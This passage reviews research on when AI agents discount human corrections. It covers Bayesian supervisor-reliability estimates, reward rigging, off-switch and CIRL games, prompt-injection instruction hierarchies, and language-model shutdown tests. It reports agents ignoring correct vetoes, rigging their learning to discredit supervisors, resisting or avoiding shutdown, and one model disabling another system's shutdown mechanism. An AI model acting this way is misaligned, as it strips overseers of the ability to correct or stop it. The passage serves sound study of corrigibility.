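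Suppose a warehouse robot sees no danger in crossing the yard, and its supervisor correctly vetoes ten crossings. Since the robot predicts that each crossing would have gone well, it scores all ten vetoes as errors. It began with a uniform prior, which treats every error rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After k errors in n labels, its estimate is:

estimated error rate = (k + 1) / (n + 2) = (10 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 11/12

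The robot therefore estimates that about 92 per cent of vetoes in the yard are wrong, although all of them were right.

### How the estimate resists later evidence

At an estimated error rate of 11/12, the robot expects its supervisor to veto 11 in 12 safe crossings and only 1 in 12 dangerous ones. A veto is therefore 11 times as likely if the crossing is safe, so the next one raises the robot's probability that the crossing is safe, for example from 95 to 99.5 per cent. The robot also counts that veto as an error, which raises the estimated error rate to 12/13.

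To bring the estimate back to one half, the robot would now have to score eleven more vetoes as correct. It scores a veto as correct only if it already expects harm or has seen some, and each successful veto prevents the harm it would need to see. An accident could provide the missing evidence, perhaps when the supervisor isn't watching.

Even then, recovery depends on what the robot has stored. If it kept all eleven vetoes, it can rescore them in light of the accident, and the estimate falls to 1/13. If it kept only the estimate, it may learn that the yard is dangerous and still distrust the supervisor in similar places. Yamagata's algorithm keeps counts of the labels for each action in each state, and older evidence about a trainer loses 2 per cent of its weight at every update. It could therefore recover, unless the designers left collisions out of the reward function, because then the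 accident would not register.

A more careful robot would allow for the possibility that the vetoes are right and the crossing is dangerous. With a uniform prior on the error rate ε, that doesn't help:

P(ten vetoes | crossing is safe) = average of ε¹⁰ = 1/11

P(ten vetoes | crossing is dangerous) = average of (1 − ε)¹⁰ = 1/11

The two probabilities are equal, so ten vetoes in a row don't change the robot's confidence. This happens because the uniform prior gives equal probability to a supervisor who is nearly always wrong and one who is nearly always right.

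The result would be very different if the robot had already checked eight of the supervisor's labels in the yard and found them all correct. The probability of the ten vetoes would then be 1/92,378 given safety and 9/19 given danger. The vetoes would favour danger by about 44,000 to 1, and a robot that had been 95 per cent sure of safety would become almost certain of danger. This assumes that the supervisor is equally reliable throughout the yard.

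Valdrighi and colleagues set lower and upper limits on the probability of each missing outcome, rather than guessing it, and train the model against the worst case within those limits. In a lending simulation, the results were close to those of a learner that had access to every outcome. Applied to the ten vetoes, this method would put the error rate anywhere from 1/12 to 11/12, which would at least make the robot's uncertainty explicit.

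### False alarms and missed interventions

Some distrust of emergency interventions is justified. A supervisor who sees a van turn into the yard has a second or two to react and may not see the whole scene. *MILE* (2025) models the decision to intervene as depending on what the person believes the robot will do and on how bad the possible outcomes are. A supervisor who doesn't know that the robot would have braked will stop it. Her intervention turns out to be a false alarm, although it was sensible given what she knew.

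When emergencies are rare, most of a good supervisor's interventions can be false alarms. If one moment in a thousand is dangerous, and she stops the robot in 90 per cent of dangerous moments and 1 per cent of safe ones, only about 8 per cent of her stops are correct. A robot that estimated her reliability from a complete and accurate record would therefore conclude that 92 per cent of her stops were mistaken. But in situations where one moment in ten is dangerous, about 91 per cent of her stops are correct, and a robot that applied the overall figure there would greatly underestimate her reliability.

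Missed interventions can also make correct ones look like mistakes. Suppose the robot carries coffee over a laptop ten times, and its owner notices and stops it on three of those trips. If the robot takes silence as approval, it counts seven votes for the route and three against. Under the policy-shaping formula with C = 0.8, it becomes 99.6 per cent sure that the route is good, so it interprets the three stops as errors by the owner.

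At least one method avoids this problem. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) train agents from emergency stops alone in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*. Each stop gives a reward of −1, and every other step gives 0. The laptop route would average −0.3, which is still worse than the 0 for a detour that nobody stops, so the missed interventions weaken the signal but don't reverse it.

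However, their method also penalises the agent for departing from its earlier policy. For a single choice between two routes with this penalty, stops multiply the earlier odds of taking the laptop route by exp(−0.3/ω), where ω is the penalty's weight. If the robot used to prefer that route by 9 to 1, it still prefers it by 6.7 to 1 with ω = 1, but with ω = 0.1 it prefers the detour by about 2 to 1. A heavy penalty can therefore have much the same effect as discounting the stops. Pronovost and colleagues include the penalty because a stop doesn't show the agent what to do instead. In their simulated moon landing, an agent that learned only to avoid being stopped for descending too fast never landed.

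*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults. The paper also cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems, 74 per cent of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

The coding study didn't involve emergencies, and Teegavarapu and colleagues don't report how often their eight supervisors took over needlessly or failed to take over. A designer therefore can't learn from either study how much distrust would be accurate when a supervisor has two seconds to decide, and would have to measure false alarms and misses separately for the people, displays and hazards in question.

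### Steering what the agent learns

An agent that plans ahead may also gain from learning the wrong reward function. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it, in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. Such an agent can sometimes steer its learning towards a reward that is easier to earn, which they call rigging.

In the paper's example, a child is unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the first answer from a parent as final. Success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor is worth 1. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", so the child asks the mother. In effect, the child has chosen a goal by choosing whom to ask. Asking the mother would still be the best strategy if it lost the child 1 point whichever career was right, since 9 is more than 1.

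A learning process is "unriggable" if the agent's behaviour can't change the reward function it expects to end up with, on average. For every policy π, the following sum over possible histories h has to be the same:

sum of P(h | π) × (average reward function that the agent holds after h)

The child's learning process fails this test because asking the mother always leads to the banker's reward and asking the father always leads to the doctor's. If each parent were equally likely to give either answer, the process would pass, because the expected result would be an even mixture of the two rewards whichever parent the child asked.

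Making a learning process unriggable doesn't always stop an agent from manipulating it. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent whose colour depends on a coin toss. It normally gets its reward for winning, but before the toss it can choose to swap the two colours' rewards. The chance of ending up with a reward for a white victory is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still choose the swap, because it then gets its reward for losing, which is much easier than winning.

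They therefore define a stronger condition, calling a process "uninfluenceable" if the right reward depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can't change, so that feedback only reveals those facts. The child's process meets this condition if the parents always agree.

The experiment closest to dismissing a correction used a small grid with money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. The agent could ask its parents which career to pursue, and it could predict that both would say "doctor". But until it asked, its reward was an even mixture of the rewards for the two careers. It learned never to ask and went straight for the money. This earned 4.9 by the agent's own calculation but −0.1 by the doctor's reward, compared with the 0.9 it would have earned by going straight for the stethoscope.

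A reliability estimate can make a learning process riggable in the same way, although Armstrong and colleagues didn't test this inference. Suppose the robot that scores every veto in the yard as an error stops obeying vetoes there once its estimated error rate reaches 11/12. The estimate remains at 1/2 if the robot stays indoors, but rises to 11/12 if it goes out and gets ten vetoes. The robot's current choice therefore affects what it will learn from later vetoes.

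With the earlier rewards of 0.6 for sorting indoors and 1 for a trip outside, the robot gives up 6 in reward from sorting over ten vetoed trips. Each later trip earns it 0.4 more than sorting would, so it breaks even after 15. An agent that optimises over a long enough period could find this strategy without representing it as a way to discredit the supervisor.

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any such process uninfluenceable by tying the reward to what would have happened under some fixed policy. For instance, designers could tell an agent to maximise the reward they would have written in an envelope an hour from now if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still tamper with the real envelope, but it would learn nothing from doing so about what they would have written. In the grid, the researchers fixed the right career as whatever the mother would say if asked, and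 the agent learned to go straight to the stethoscope.

This works only if the designers specify the process carefully in advance. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it is running. But supervisors may need to modify it when they discover that the original process was wrong.

### An experiment that would test the whole sequence

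No published experiment seems to follow one trained agent from correct vetoes, through a falling estimate of its supervisor's reliability, to harm that the vetoes would have prevented. (The search behind this statement was limited and could have missed one.)

A simulated warehouse would be enough to test whether a robot comes to treat correct vetoes as noise. The robot would first learn from ordinary labels with a known error rate. Vehicles would then start to cross the yard, and a simulated supervisor would veto the robot's dangerous crossings before they began. For every veto, the researchers would also run a copy of the simulation, hidden from the robot, in which it crossed anyway. This would show them which vetoes were correct without giving the robot that information.

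They could compare four robots that differ only in how they treat feedback:

- One gives all labels equal weight.
- One estimates a single error rate for the supervisor.
- One estimates a separate error rate for the yard and scores vetoes by its own predictions.
- One does the same but sees the hidden outcome for a random tenth of the vetoes.

The experiment would mainly measure the gap between the estimated and true error rates in the yard, and the number of collisions after the supervisor leaves. If the account above is right, the third robot's estimate should rise while the true error rate stays at zero, and the fourth robot's estimate should not rise. The researchers should also run a version in which the supervisor is wrong about the yard, since a robot that trusted every veto would do badly only in this version.

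Testing for rigging would take one more comparison, between two robots that use the third robot's method and can choose how often to enter the yard. One of them would have its reliability estimate frozen. If the other robot provoked more vetoes early on and then ignored them, that would be evidence of an incentive for rigging. If both behaved alike, the falling estimate would be an ordinary error of inference.

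## When is an agent right to discount a correction, and when does this defeat oversight?

An agent can be right that a veto is probably mistaken and still be wrong to ignore it. Suppose a warehouse robot is about to cross a yard, and 5 per cent of crossings like this one would be harmful. Its supervisor vetoes 95 per cent of the harmful crossings, but also some harmless ones. If she vetoes 1 per cent of the harmless ones, the probability of harm after a veto is:

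0.05 × 0.95 / ( 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.01 ) ≈ 0.83

If she vetoes 30 per cent of the harmless ones, the same formula gives 0.14, so six out of seven of her vetoes are false alarms.

What the robot should do also depends on the stakes. Say a harmless crossing is worth 1, a harmful one costs 100, and stopping is worth 0. If p is the probability of harm, crossing pays only if:

(1 − p) − 100·p > 0, which means p < 1/101 ≈ 0.0099

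At p = 0.14, the robot would lose about 13 on average by crossing, so it should stop for either supervisor. The possible harm is large enough to justify stopping even on weak evidence of danger.

No rate of false alarms could justify overriding her here. Even if she vetoed every harmless crossing, p would be 0.048 after a veto. The robot shouldn't cross without consulting her either, since p is 0.05 before she reacts. Crossing is worthwhile only if she had the chance to object and didn't, which brings p below 0.004 for both supervisors.

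The supervisor's reliability matters more when the stakes are lower. If a harmful crossing carries a penalty of 5 instead of 100, crossing is the better choice when p is below 1/6, or about 0.17. The robot should then obey a supervisor who rarely raises false alarms and override one who often does.

All this assumes that the robot's figures are right. Suppose the harm is 100 again, but the robot has never seen an accident and believes that only one crossing in 2,000 is harmful. If it also believes that she vetoes 30 per cent of harmless crossings, it puts p at 0.0016 after a veto and crosses. It would have obeyed if it had made only one of these mistakes. If it had correctly believed that 5 per cent of crossings are harmful, it would have stopped. If it had believed that she vetoes only 1 per cent of harmless crossings, it would have put p at 0.045 and stopped too. The robot in the previous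 section that scored vetoes by its own predictions makes both mistakes, because its belief that the yard is safe is also its reason for thinking the vetoes are wrong.

### What deference gains and loses

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that wants what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action whose value to her is U. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or wait and let her decide whether to switch it off. If she allows the action exactly when U is positive, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, even if it is almost certain the action is good.

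People make mistakes, however. If the action looks good on average, the robot's gain from waiting instead of acting at once is:

gain = expected value of [ −U × P(she switches it off, given U) ]

Bad actions that she stops add to the gain, and good ones that she stops subtract from it. In the yard with a harm of 5, if she vetoes a fraction f of harmless crossings, the gain is:

0.05 × 0.95 × 5 − 0.95 × f = 0.2375 − 0.95·f

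This is 0.228 for f = 0.01 and −0.048 for f = 0.3. Deferring to her stops paying once f passes 0.25.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive another version for a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

gain = σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × P(she overrules the robot's best guess)

The slope is the increase in the probability that she allows the action per unit of extra value. The first term is what the robot gains because her decision depends on U. The second is what it would lose if the switch went off at random, for example because of lightning.

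The table applies this formula to invented cases. The robot expects the action to be worth 1, and the human judges its value with a random error whose standard deviation is 1 or 2.

| Robot's uncertainty (σ) | Gain from waiting, human error 1 | Gain from waiting, human error 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.32 | +0.17 |
| 0.5 | −0.13 | −0.27 |

A very uncertain robot gains from asking either judge, even the worse one, but a robot that is already confident loses by asking the better judge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car knows it should drive there safely and the toddler can't judge its driving.

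A designer can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In one set of simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, and this loss grew with the number of actions it had to choose from.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

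Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their model is limited in an important way, because the robot learns about U only from the human's decision. A robot with other sources of information might do better by disabling the switch, learning what it can, and then deciding for itself.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, considers an agent that regards its goal as settled and sees no chance that an override would correct a mistake. Such an agent sees the possibility of being overridden only as a risk to its goal, whatever that goal is. Clark acknowledges that researchers disagree about how common such agents are.

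### Doing better than the order

In the off-switch game, the human gives one answer about one action. Milli and colleagues study a longer interaction, which they call a supervision POMDP. In a POMDP (partially observable MDP), the agent can't see part of the state, which here is the weights in the human's reward function. At each step, the human orders an action, and the robot sees the order and decides what to do.

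They define the robot's autonomy advantage as the extra reward it earns by using its own judgement:

autonomy advantage = expected value of [ R(action the robot takes) − R(action she ordered) ]

A robot that always obeys has an advantage of exactly zero, so a robot can only have a positive one if it sometimes disobeys.

A robot with a correct model never does worse on average than one that always obeys. The proof is short when the robot's actions don't affect later steps. The robot takes the action with the highest expected reward given all the orders so far. Since the ordered action is one of its options, the action it chooses has at least as high an expected reward. But the robot calculates expected reward from its own beliefs. If those beliefs are wrong, its choice may earn less real reward on average than obeying would.

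With a correct model, the best robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise it obeys less as it learns, until it follows her only when her order is the best action. It eventually gains more from disobeying a less rational human, but takes longer to reach that gain because it learns less from her orders about what she wants.

Milli and colleagues simulated this with 10 actions at each step, each described by 10 random features. The human chose her orders according to the Boltzmann model with β = 0.5 (2 in their notation, which uses the reciprocal). The robot used the maximum-likelihood estimate, the weights that make her past orders most probable.

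This estimate makes the robot's behaviour insensitive to errors in β. If the robot assumes the wrong value, all its estimated weights grow or shrink by the same factor, so it still ranks the actions the same way. The theoretically best robot lacks this protection because it also uses its prior beliefs about the weights, and β determines how heavily the human's orders count against them.

Errors in the list of features did more damage. With features missing, the robot obeyed less than it should have, and its autonomy advantage could become negative, so plain obedience would have been better. With irrelevant features added, it still had a positive advantage and obeyed more than a robot with the right list, presumably because extra features gave it more ways to make sense of an order. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

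This is compatible with the experiments on physical corrections, where a richer set of features made it easier for a robot to find a false explanation for a push. A robot that obeys an order for the wrong reason still does what the human wants at that moment, though it may learn the wrong lesson from the order.

### A test for missing features

Suppose a robot evaluates paths only by their height, and its owner orders it to take the middle one of three because only that path avoids a baby. By the robot's measure, the highest path is best if she likes height and the lowest is best if she dislikes it. No weight on height makes the middle path best, so the robot won't take it, even if this is her first order.

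Milli and colleagues turn this into a test. A robot that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate follows a first order whenever some set of weights would make it the best action. If it often finds that it wouldn't have followed a first order, its list of features is probably incomplete. The test works as follows:

- The robot obeys every order for an initial period.
- For each of these orders, it estimates the weights from that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the same action.
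- If it would have done so nearly every time, it starts to act on its own estimates. Otherwise it goes on obeying.

With an initial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when no features were missing.

The test can't detect every gap, though. Three points that don't lie on a line are always the corners of a triangle, and ten actions described by nine random features are likewise all corners, each of which is the best action for some set of weights. A robot that knows nine of the ten features in the simulation will therefore pass the test every time. A robot that knows only one feature would soon notice that something was wrong, because only two of the ten actions could ever be best.

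The test also misses rare corrections. If one order in a thousand is a veto that the robot can't explain, an initial period of ten orders has about a 1 per cent chance of including one. The robot will probably pass based on ordinary orders alone, and will already be acting on its own estimates when the first such veto arrives.

### A robot with an error in its reward function

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, replies that these guarantees fail in the situation where people most need an off switch, when the designers have made a mistake. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, on which the off-switch game is based.)

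In his example, the robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one. Half of all humans value the risky action at 2 and the other half at −50. The robot can learn which kind of human it has from her order. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, in which case the robot thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so a faulty robot takes the risky action whatever she says.

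In 5 per cent of cases the robot is faulty and the human values the risky action at −50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. Even if every other case earned the maximum of 2, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6, so no strategy the human adopts can make it positive.

Carey then adds a shutdown instruction that the human can give after the robot has started on the risky path. A robot that treats the instruction as more evidence ignores it, because both values it considers possible are better than shutting down. If the designers instead hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the human can order the safe action and then order a shutdown if the robot disobeys. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

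He also tries letting the robot avoid the place where the shutdown instruction works, and changing its reward for shutting down.

| Version of the game | Best average result for the human |
|---|---|
| No shutdown instruction | Negative |
| Shutdown instruction that the robot may ignore | Negative |
| Hard-coded shutdown | Positive (0.9 with the strategy above) |
| Hard-coded shutdown that the robot can avoid | Negative |
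| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | Zero |
| The same, with compensation for shutting down, if avoiding it costs a little | Positive |
| The same, with compensation for shutting down, if avoiding it gains a little | Negative |

If the reward for shutting down is large, working robots shut down as well, so nothing gets done. The compensation in the last two rows equals whatever the robot would have expected to earn by carrying on. This removes its reason to resist once the human can stop it, but even a tiny gain from another route is enough to make it avoid reaching that point. Carey suggests that the robot might find such a gain by using the button's hardware for something else.

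He chose these numbers to make a point, not to estimate how common such errors are. With the same payoffs and no shutdown instruction, a working robot earns 1.5 on average and a faulty one −24, so the overall average becomes positive if the chance of a sign error is below about 6 per cent. But designers can't easily estimate the chance that they've made a mistake they haven't noticed.

This example doesn't contradict Milli and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about the reward are correct given the evidence. A robot with a sign error can watch the human forever without correcting it, since the correct reward function isn't among those it considers. Carey says an incorrect prior could cause the same problem.

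He also objects to the test for missing features. Suppose the robot's software stores "stop" and "slow down" as the same action, and always carries it out by slowing down. When the human repeatedly orders the robot to stop, its predictions perfectly match its record of her orders, so it passes the test and then keeps slowing down instead of stopping. The test compares the robot's model with that record, so it can't reveal an error that affects both.

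Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small module that engineers can verify, rather than on the whole reward function and prior being correct. The rest of the system would also need to have no incentive to remove or avoid the module. He thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't provide one.

### When the human and the robot know different things

Carey's robot ignores the human because its model is wrong. Garber and colleagues show that a robot can have good reason not to consult the human even when its model is right and the human is perfectly rational. In their file-deletion example, described earlier, the best plan is for the assistant to run some code without asking, because the human can't see which version of the operating system the code suits.

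The assistant can ask the user less often when she knows more. In a variant of the example, the user has version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 with equal probability, and the code is equally likely to be of type A or type B. Only the assistant sees the type. The table shows the payoff for running the code, and not running it has a payoff of 0.

| Version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
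| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she sees only the first digit of the version, the assistant should always ask. She refuses on 1.0 and 1.1 and agrees on 2.0, and the average payoff is 1.

If she sees the whole number, she refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 1.1 and 2.0. These are good answers for type B, but for type A she now refuses in a case where the code would have worked and agrees in a case where it fails. The assistant does better if it runs type A without asking and asks only about type B, which raises the average payoff to 4/3. Giving her more information helps both of them, but it also leads the assistant to ask less.

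More communication can have the same effect if the channel is too narrow for the assistant to tell her everything it has observed. If the assistant can tell her everything, always asking is one of the best plans.

These results concern whether a robot should ask, and in the model the decision of a human who is asked is always final, so they don't show that a robot should override a veto it has already received. Garber and colleagues also assume that asking doesn't reduce the payoff and that there is only one round. They add that the payoffs may leave out things the human cares about, so the plan with the highest payoff may not be the one she wants.

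### Uncertainty learned from data

Most versions of the off-switch game assume that the robot is uncertain about the human's preferences. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), this uncertainty comes from learning. The human first tells the robot which option she prefers in each of several pairs, such as risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot estimates how much she values each option, then considers a new one. It can adopt the new option, keep the current one, or ask her.

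If a person's choices contain random errors and a robot has no uncertainty about her preferences, asking her is provably never the robot's best decision. The robot has nothing to learn from her answer, and she might choose wrongly. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for the robot to ask, though it isn't always sufficient.

They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons. Some versions of the robot tracked a range of possible preferences and sometimes asked the human. A version that kept only its single best estimate never did. Keeping one estimate didn't make it more accurate, but without a measure of its uncertainty, the robot acted as if it couldn't be wrong. A reward model that gives each option one score has the same limitation, so a designer who chooses one may unintentionally prevent the agent from ever asking.

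A robot without uncertainty won't ask even a perfectly rational human if it is penalised for asking. Benavoli and colleagues therefore advise people who want to keep an off switch not to impose such a penalty.

In a later paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the same researchers describe how a careful person can look unreliable. Sometimes she has no preference between two options because they are good in ways she can't compare. If she has to pick one anyway, she may pick differently on different days. A robot that assumes she always has a preference will interpret this as error and have less reason to defer to her. Letting her answer "I can't compare these" would avoid the problem.

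The link between human error and deference can also change when there is more than one robot. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, model two robots that can each hand their choice to a human. The robots are unsure whether each has an action that is best whatever the other does, or whether the best action depends entirely on the other's choice, as in rock-paper-scissors. In part of the range the researchers examined, a robot became more willing to accept supervision as the human became less rational, a result they call counterintuitive. Results for a single robot may therefore not carry over to groups.

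### Conditions for discounting a correction

An agent has good grounds for discounting a correction if it estimates the human's reliability from something other than its own opinion of the action. In the yard with a harm of 5, the right decision depends on whether the supervisor vetoes more than 25 per cent of harmless crossings. If her true rate is 30 per cent, it takes about 340 harmless crossings to be fairly sure that the rate is above 25 per cent. Someone also has to establish that those crossings were harmless, either in a simulation or by letting some vetoed crossings go ahead. A sample that size would include only about 18 harmful crossings, so it would give a much rougher estimate of how many of those she vetoes.

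The agent also has to be reliable in the situations where the human is not. The owner's error rate alone doesn't show who is probably wrong when she and the robot disagree, as in the earlier example where she pushes the arm onto a lower path. If the robot's camera works as badly in a dim hallway as her eyes do, her mistakes there are no reason to override her. A robot that compared her error rate in the hallway with its own average over the whole house would be far too confident.

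An agent that isn't sure can often ask again. With a harm of 5, a single veto from the supervisor with many false alarms leaves the probability of harm at 0.14, which is low enough for the robot to cross. If a second person with the same error rates independently vetoes the crossing, the probability rises to 0.35 and the robot should stop. The second veto adds no information if both people are watching through the same faulty camera.

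Discounting is also safer if people can undo its results. If a robot ignores a correction and puts a box on the wrong shelf, someone can move the box, and the robot can learn that the correction was right. If the robot causes a collision in the yard, learning this afterward doesn't undo the damage. The conditions conflict to some extent, because the easiest way to measure a supervisor's false alarms is to let some vetoed actions go ahead, which is acceptable only when the possible harm is small or the test is in a simulation.

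However, stopping isn't always the cautious choice. The earlier calculation with a harm of 100 gave stopping a value of 0. If the robot were a car in a busy lane and a sudden stop had an average value of −20, carrying on would be better whenever p was below about 0.21, so at p = 0.14 the car would be right not to stop immediately. Designers can avoid this conflict by giving the car a safe way to obey, such as slowing down and pulling over.

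Finally, the human needs a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs. The agent can then give a doubtful veto little weight when it updates its estimate of the reward, but still obey it. If its reliability model is wrong, it will learn too little from her, but she can still prevent the harm. Without such a stop, the same error can affect which action the agent chooses, how much it trusts her correction and whether it obeys, as in Carey's example. An agent that can influence its estimate of her reliability may also gain by lowering it, which is the rigging problem from the previous section.

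Some formal designs try to build this priority into the agent's preferences. In their later paper, Benavoli and colleagues rank a shutdown instruction above any amount of task success. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds on the game of Garber and colleagues.

A stop button that always works still depends on someone pressing it. Clark argues that even an agent with a correctly specified goal of human welfare could have an incentive to make an override less likely, because it could do so without harming anyone. It might influence the people in charge or make itself indispensable to them, so that they would no longer be willing to press the button.

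## Do language-model agents dismiss human corrections?

Language-model agents write code, run commands and look things up for people, and in tests some of them keep working after being told to stop. Unlike many of the agents in earlier sections, a language model has no explicit estimate of a person's reliability that researchers can read. To find out why a model ignored an instruction, researchers have to vary the instruction or rely on the model's stated reasons.

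### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Thorstad (2026) describes the best-known shutdown test in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems and to run a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned the model that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

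The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often the models resisted shutdown. When the user's message told them to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67 per cent when the researchers told it to allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task, and to 2 per cent when they told it that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

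Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the models were unsure which instruction took priority. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar environment, with 1,000 runs for each wording of the instructions.

| What the user's message said about shutdown | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
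| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |

Their measure is stricter than Palisade's. A run counted as compliant only if Gemini's next step was to run the command that triggered the shutdown. Runs in which it first tried to save its answers counted as failures, as did runs in which it did nothing, sometimes apparently as a way of accepting shutdown. The third wording also included an instruction to keep running the command, so the rise from 84 to 100 per cent may not be due only to the clearer priority.

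Gemini also complied every time the shutdown order came after it had submitted its answers. The Google DeepMind researchers conclude that the model was trying to finish its task and that this environment provides little evidence of a drive to survive, though they don't rule one out. Schlatter and colleagues also connect the resistance with the task in their 2026 paper, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*.

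A small replication, BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, found that o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs with one of Palisade's prompts and in none of 100 with the clarified prompts. Zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent.

A commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected that a clear instruction may only outweigh the model's reasoning that shutdown gets in the way of its goal, and that this reasoning would remain in situations where nobody had written an instruction. One of the researchers replied that the model had a specific task that shutdown would have stopped, which explains the results without any general tendency to avoid shutdown. Both accounts predict that clear instructions will work, so these experiments can't show which is right.

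In 33 per cent of the failed runs with the first wording, Gemini's written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. With the second wording, in which the user said to comply, this rose to 89 per cent of the failed runs. This is some evidence that Gemini doubted the message itself, but the doubts may not have caused the failures, and Gemini was right that somebody was testing it.

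Suspecting a test can also make a model behave better. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (a developer's report on a new model), quoted in Futurism's *Out of Alignment*, the model recognised many alignment evaluations as tests and then generally behaved unusually well. This differs from rejecting a genuine instruction as fake, but it means good behaviour in a recognisable test may not carry over to real use.

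Later experiments have tested whether models protect other AI systems. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that in 99.7 per cent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another system with which it had a history of positive interactions. Song, who led the team, said that the prompts did not stress the importance of completing a task. A separate Google DeepMind team had found that models almost never schemed to preserve themselves without such language. This makes Song's result harder to explain by how the prompts described the task, but it doesn't show how a model responds when someone tells it to stop its own work.

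### Trust by source

Developers train models to discount instructions from some sources. The system prompt, which the developer writes, ranks highest, followed by the user's messages and then by tool outputs such as web pages, files and emails. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) defines an instruction's privilege as its authority over the model's behaviour, which depends on how much the designer trusts the instruction's source.

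The ranking protects against prompt injection, in which somebody places instructions in text that the agent will read. In an example from *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), the system prompt forbids an agent from sharing project details outside an organisation. If the agent opens an email that asks for those details, it should treat the request as part of the email's contents, not as an order. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels, with data and tool outputs at the bottom. The model has to follow both instructions if they are compatible and the higher-ranked one if they conflict.

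This approach discounts instructions by channel, using a ranking that the designers fix in advance. A source doesn't lose rank by disagreeing with the model, whereas a trainer could lose credibility that way in the methods described earlier. The ranking concerns authority, not accuracy, so an agent can believe a web page's weather forecast without obeying a command on the same page. But a genuine command to stop looks much like a fake one if it arrives through a low-ranking channel.

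This may have affected the maths tests. The user set the task, but the shutdown warning appeared in the output of a command. An agent that follows the ranking has some reason to put the user's task first until the user says shutdown is acceptable, which fits Gemini's jump from 7 to 84 per cent. According to BlueDot, Palisade also found that models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. This fits less well, because the system prompt should rank higher.

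### Genuine and planted orders to stop

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to a request to stop when they can check who sent it. They took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off at a random point, inserted the request and noted the model's response. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or ask for a check of the request's digital signature, which showed whether the trusted operator had sent it. The recordings came from two sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' conversations with coding agents.

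In 63,000 trials, seven models did not comply in 0.8 per cent of responses on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. The researchers had earlier run a version without signatures on the two sets of programming tasks. In another test, they planted stop requests in the files and query results that the agent read while working. The correct response was to carry on. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

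| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no signature check | Stopped for a planted request, no signature check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
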